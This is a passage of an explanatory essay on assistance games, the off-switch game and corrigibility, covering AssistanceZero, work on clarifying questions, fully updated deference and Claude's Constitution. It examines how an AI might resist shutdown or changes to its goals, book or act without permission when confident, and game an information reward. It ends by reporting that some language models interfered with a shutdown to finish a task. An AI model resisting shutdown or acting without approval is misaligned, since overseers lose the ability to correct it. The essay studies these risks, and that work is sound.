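|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

The reward-maximising models predicted people badly because they built far more efficiently than people do. The reward also depends little on the order of work, since a correct block earns the same point whether it comes first or last, whereas real builders have habits about order. The PPO model, which was roughly the noisy rationality model of IRL, had the largest error. Pure imitation predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated until it fell well behind real builders. The researchers chose imitation with search, which kept pace with people and produced the most helpful machines.

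### The comparison with RLHF

*AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as a replacement for RLHF, with three claimed advantages. The machine stays uncertain about the goal. It plans over a whole interaction, so it can ask a clarifying question now to act better later. Its reward depends on what the person wants, so it gains nothing by misleading a rater into approving bad work.

The third advantage requires the training process to have access to the goal. In Minecraft, the program has the blueprint and can check every block. For most requests to a chatbot, nobody has written down a complete goal, so a judge has to score the result, and a machine might learn to fool the judge.

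The experiment did not test these claims against RLHF itself. RLHF normally assumes a single agent, but in Minecraft a second player is also acting. RLHF also needs raters to compare individual responses, but more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is unclear how a rater would judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. The researchers instead compared their machine with one trained by imitation, the stage that precedes RLHF in a chatbot. They note that in language models this stage alone often performs nearly as well as full RLHF. That may not hold in Minecraft, where the imitator had only nine sessions of a human assistant to copy, so its rating of 1.7 is weak evidence about RLHF.

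### Assistance games with language models

*AssistanceZero* also sketches a version for chatbots. The actions are messages, θ is a written description of a task, one language model simulates the person, and another, with access to the description, judges the result.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small language models as assistants in much this way and tested them with 283 people on writing tasks. When an ordinary language model had played the person during training, participants preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred it 58% of the time when the person had been played by a model fine-tuned on messages from real users. Using a larger model to play the person helped only if it had also learned from real users.

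A machine can also learn bad habits from a poor human model. In preliminary runs for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a machine was rewarded for questions that drew out information. The simulated person revealed the next part of its goal in response to any vague question, so the machine learned to keep asking whether there was anything else it should know. The researchers had to make the simulated person stricter.

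Other researchers use the game to decide when a machine should ask a question, without training it further. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them. The system then simulates the answers to a possible question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

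Suppose again that the guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and that asking lowers the payoff by 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 and asking first is worth 0.9, so the machine asks. If it assigns 95% probability to one drink, acting is worth 0.95, so it doesn't ask. When the two drinks are equally likely, it should still act at once if the guest can correct a mistake at a loss of 0.1, because a correction is needed only half the time and the expected value is again 0.95.

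On simulated cooking tasks, this system satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences, against 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models did not become better at asking useful questions with more reasoning effort, and they asked fewer of them. All the users in these tests were simulated.

Language models also ease the old requirement that someone specify the possible values of θ before the game starts. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, a language model proposes new candidate goals as a conversation proceeds and judges which are more likely.

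It may be possible to help people without inferring their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes they want, and to let the user take over when an important decision comes up. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

### Whether a trained network plays the game

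Rohin Shah, who has used deep learning to solve assistance games, doubts that the framework would make a system built by deep learning safe. Deep learning searches for a program that scores well in training, and that program later makes the decisions. To provide the safety of an assistance game, the program itself would have to remain uncertain about what people want and learn from watching them. Training constrains only what the program does on the training examples. Many programs could do well on those examples, and only some of them would reason this way. This is the inner alignment problem, which a better objective doesn't solve.

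The Minecraft results are consistent with his concern. The machine performed just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the network was choosing good moves by itself. We can't determine from its score whether it was weighing possible blueprints or following rules of thumb that suit most houses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system avoids part of this difficulty because ordinary code outside the network stores the possible intents and compares asking with acting. But the weights and predicted answers still come from a language model, and engineers can't check those as easily.

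Shah later rejected the stronger claim that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. He distinguishes what an AI system should do from how to make it do that. Assistance games address the first question and deep learning the second, so people can use them together. He also observed that chatbots had turned out to behave much like assistants, but doubted that research on assistance games had contributed much to this. He regards the second question as more pressing, and on balance is mildly against further work on assistance games.

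## Whether uncertainty makes a machine accept correction

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from interfering with it, including by switching it off. A machine that is unsure what a person wants might allow interference, because the person's attempt to stop it is evidence about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this argument and proved that, under certain assumptions, uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer, which means letting the person approve, correct or stop what it is about to do.

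### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which may be positive or negative. The person knows U but the machine does not. The machine has three options:

- act at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the machine off, for 0.

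As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff.

A rational person approves the action if U is positive and refuses if U is negative. If U is 5, asking yields 5, the same as acting and better than switching off. If U is −5, asking yields 0, the same as switching off and better than acting. Asking always does as well as the better of the other two options, so it can't be worse on average, whatever probabilities the machine assigns to the values of U. If it assigns some probability to both positive and negative values, asking is strictly better on average.

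Russell illustrates this with a machine that can book an expensive hotel for someone. It believes the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the machine asks first, there is a 60% chance that the person wants the hotel, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that the person refuses, in which case the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

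The theorem also covers a machine that is nearly sure. If the range is −10 to 90, the machine is 90% confident that the person wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The machine still asks, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 points to half a point.

The proof works only if the person's choice depends on U. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting to see whether it was triggered would be worth some fraction of the value of acting. That is never more than the machine would get by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

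The proof also assumes that the machine already aims to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such a machine is a difficult open problem. If the machine is uncertain about some other goal, the theorem gives it no reason to defer, because the person's answer has no bearing on that goal.

### When the person judges badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their own counterexample, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

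They derive a formula for this trade-off. If the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the better alternative is

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how much the chance of approval rises when U rises by one point, so it measures how well the person's choices follow the action's value. P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Suppose driving on is worth 10 points on average, and the toddler presses the switch half the time whatever the car is doing. The slope is 0, so asking is 10 × 0.5 = 5 points worse than driving on.

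If the machine is certain, σ² is 0 and only the loss remains. The machine therefore stops asking as soon as it thinks the person might err. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a version of this for machines that learn from people's choices. It also reports 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 error-prone choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, whereas machines that also tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did. If asking has any drawback, a machine that is certain won't ask even a perfectly rational person.

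In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to ask the human but worse at choosing what to propose, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot make a machine both useful and open to correction by making it as uncertain as possible.

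Few people would want a self-driving car to obey a toddler, so it is often right for a machine to defer less to people with poor judgment. But the machine relies on its model of humans to identify those people, and a machine with a bad model could treat a competent adult like a toddler.

### When the answer may be wrong

Even a person with perfect judgement may give a misleading answer. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the machine may mishear, and that people sometimes lie about their preferences, even to themselves. Suppose yes and no are confused with probability ε.

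In Russell's example, the person wants the hotel 60% of the time, and booking it is then worth 30 on average. The other 40% of the time, booking it is worth −20 on average. If the person's answer is wrong with probability ε, the machine sometimes fails to book a hotel the person wants or books one they don't. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 20 × ε, or 18 − 26ε. The same calculation for the more confident machine gives 40.5 − 41ε.

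| Believed value of the hotel | Book at once | Ask, no errors | Ask, error rate ε | Booking is better when ε is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 18 − 26ε | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 − 41ε | about 1.2% |

An error rate of 31% would be remarkable, but 1.2% is easy to imagine. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case in which the machine is confident enough beforehand that it doesn't ask.

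Such a machine might still listen to the person without letting them decide. At an error rate of 2%, a refusal lowers the confident machine's probability that the person wants the hotel from 90% to about 16%. But the possible gain averages 45 and the possible loss only 5, so booking is still worth about 2.8 and the machine would book anyway if it could. Listening and then deciding for itself is worth 40, while deferring is worth about 39.7.

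One reply is that the machine is right to book, given what it believes, and Neth accepts this if the machine's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to work without designers having to specify people's preferences correctly, and a correct prior over preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. In one of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. Neth argues that a machine that was confident enough in the plan would carry it out without asking.

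### When the machine does not value the answer

Neth also questions whether a machine will always seek more information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. His proof assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to his, but a real machine may not meet Good's conditions.

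Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may prefer to avoid evidence because it might be misled. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines will have to approximate it. If the confident machine in the hotel example thinks it has a 2% chance of drawing the wrong conclusion from the answer, it is in the same position as a machine that might mishear the answer.

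Designers could avoid the first problem by building only machines that maximise expected value. Neth replies that many people give extra weight to worst cases and may want machines that do the same.

This objection is weaker against the original game, where the person's decision takes effect automatically and is always right. Asking therefore does at least as well as the alternatives for every value of U, and a machine can calculate this without placing any value on information. The objection matters when the machine hears the answer and then makes its own choice.

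### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and the machine has obtained code to do it. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

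| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the person approves. The average payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields 3 or −1. Modern code yields 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the person refuses. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4, and no other joint policy does as well. So a machine that serves a perfectly rational person may still do best by sometimes acting without permission.

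The machine can solve this problem by describing the code when it asks. The person can then approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, which raises the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, makes the machine defer less often in the best joint policy. The extra information can make it worthwhile for the machine to ask only in certain situations, so that the person learns something from the request itself.

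In the file game, the person benefits when the machine doesn't ask, but only on the assumption that the two have the same goal. People want an off switch mainly in case that assumption is false.

### Fully updated deference

The objections so far concern a single decision. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers a machine that can keep learning. If the machine defers only because the person knows something it does not, it has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can.

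Suppose a machine manages a piece of land and gives equal probability to people wanting a wood, a farm or a lake there. It begins to favour the wood and plants some trees, then sees people heading for its off switch. It infers that the wood was wrong, which leaves the farm and the lake at 50% each. Suppose the right choice is worth 100 if the machine carries it out and 60 if people carry it out without the machine's help.

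| Option | If people want a farm | If people want a lake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep planting the wood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make a farm | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make a lake | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Find out which, then make it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row, the machine prefers to shut down, even though it is better than people at this kind of work. This is the argument that uncertainty makes a machine defer to people. The argument no longer holds when the last row is included, because staying on and learning first scores 35 points more than shutting down, even after losing 5 points to the delay. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

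If people do want a farm or a lake, they get something worth 95 instead of 60. But if they want a meadow, which the machine never considered, it will still settle on a farm or a lake and expect 95, while the true value may be 0. Shutting down would have been much better, but nothing in the machine's beliefs implies that. The same reasoning gives it a motive to resist changes to its list of candidates.

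Arbital argues that designers would remove the machine's reason to defer if they made it believe that it cannot learn which candidate is right. The machine defers because it believes that people will act on the right candidate, and if they do, it can learn which one that is by watching them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short exchange on this question between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the problem. Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the machine would ask first unless it were certain that the person would allow it. He also thought that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out everything better. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering,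 which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people now know how to write to end up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree about whether the machine's model of what people want could end up wrong and impossible to correct.

Three other researchers have replied, and their arguments depend on the same question. Ivan Vendrov argues that the example combines two problems. If the prior gives no probability to what people want, the fault is in the prior, which is a separate problem from deference. If the prior does give it some probability, he says, a machine that refuses to shut down is either right that people will be better off if it keeps running, or has made a kind of mistake that more capable machines should make less often. He doesn't conclude that the whole approach will work, because developers may select machines more for effective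 action than for accurate beliefs.

Rohin Shah sees nothing wrong with a machine that eventually pursues a fixed goal, if it has learned the goal properly. People fear fixed goals because they expect to write them down incorrectly, but this machine would first spend a long time gathering information. He compares the machine to parents who don't give up their lives because an angry toddler wishes them dead. He grants that nobody knows how to specify the prior and the human model correctly, and that a small error might be disastrous. He isn't sure the error would be disastrous, since there is plenty of evidence that people do not want to be killed.

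Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, explains that many researchers find the problem convincing because they already expect the prior to be wrong or the data to leave people's values undetermined. They wanted deference as a fallback in case value learning failed, but uncertainty does not provide one in the long run. Christiano agrees, but he thinks value learning could still work well enough for a limited period, or teach a machine the narrower lesson that people want to be able to correct it.

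Vendrov is right that the fault lies in the prior, but separating the two problems does not make the prior easier to get right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing more behaviour cannot correct wrong normative assumptions. Greater capability would not correct them either, because the machine would judge the evidence by those same assumptions. Christiano's reading is therefore the most convincing. Uncertainty helps while the machine is still learning, but it can't protect people once the machine has finished learning and reached the wrong answer.

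### Deference as a separate priority

Other proposals make deference an aim in itself. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives a machine five separate objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights differ enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

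In the hotel example, waiting for approval scores +1 on the deference objective and acting without it scores −1. Booking without permission can gain at most 60 points on the task. If those were the only two objectives, any weight above 30 on deference would make waiting the better choice, however confident the machine was and however often the person erred. Nayebi's full conditions also account for the other three objectives. He proves that a machine meeting them always waits when it can, even when it knows things the person doesn't.

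This guarantee has drawbacks. In the file game, a machine that always asked without describing the code would lower the average payoff from 7/4 to 1. The car would also have to wait for the toddler's approval, unless its designers had specified whose approval counts. Nayebi proves that deference and benefit are logically independent. For example, a machine can defer perfectly and still do harm if the person approves harmful actions. To show that people benefit, he has to assume that they switch the machine off whenever they expect its action to be worse than stopping.

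The machine must also learn the five objectives, perhaps imperfectly. Nayebi shows that in a single decision, the chance of a safety failure is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. This replaces the problem of specifying everything people want with several smaller ones, such as measuring whether a statement is true. He acknowledges that measuring truthfulness and side effects in tasks lasting many hours will need better data.

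*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its commercial Claude models, generally puts "broad safety" above ethics for now. Broad safety mainly requires Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given current models mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the models being aware of it, and people need to be able to notice and correct such errors. This priority also covers a machine that is confident but wrong, a case that uncertainty does not address.

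The constitution also gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when those who instruct Claude disagree about safety, and the priority doesn't extend to someone who has stolen the model. Anthropic expects the restrictions to loosen as alignment research matures.

Unlike Nayebi's weights, this priority comes with no proof. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always follow the constitution. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages.
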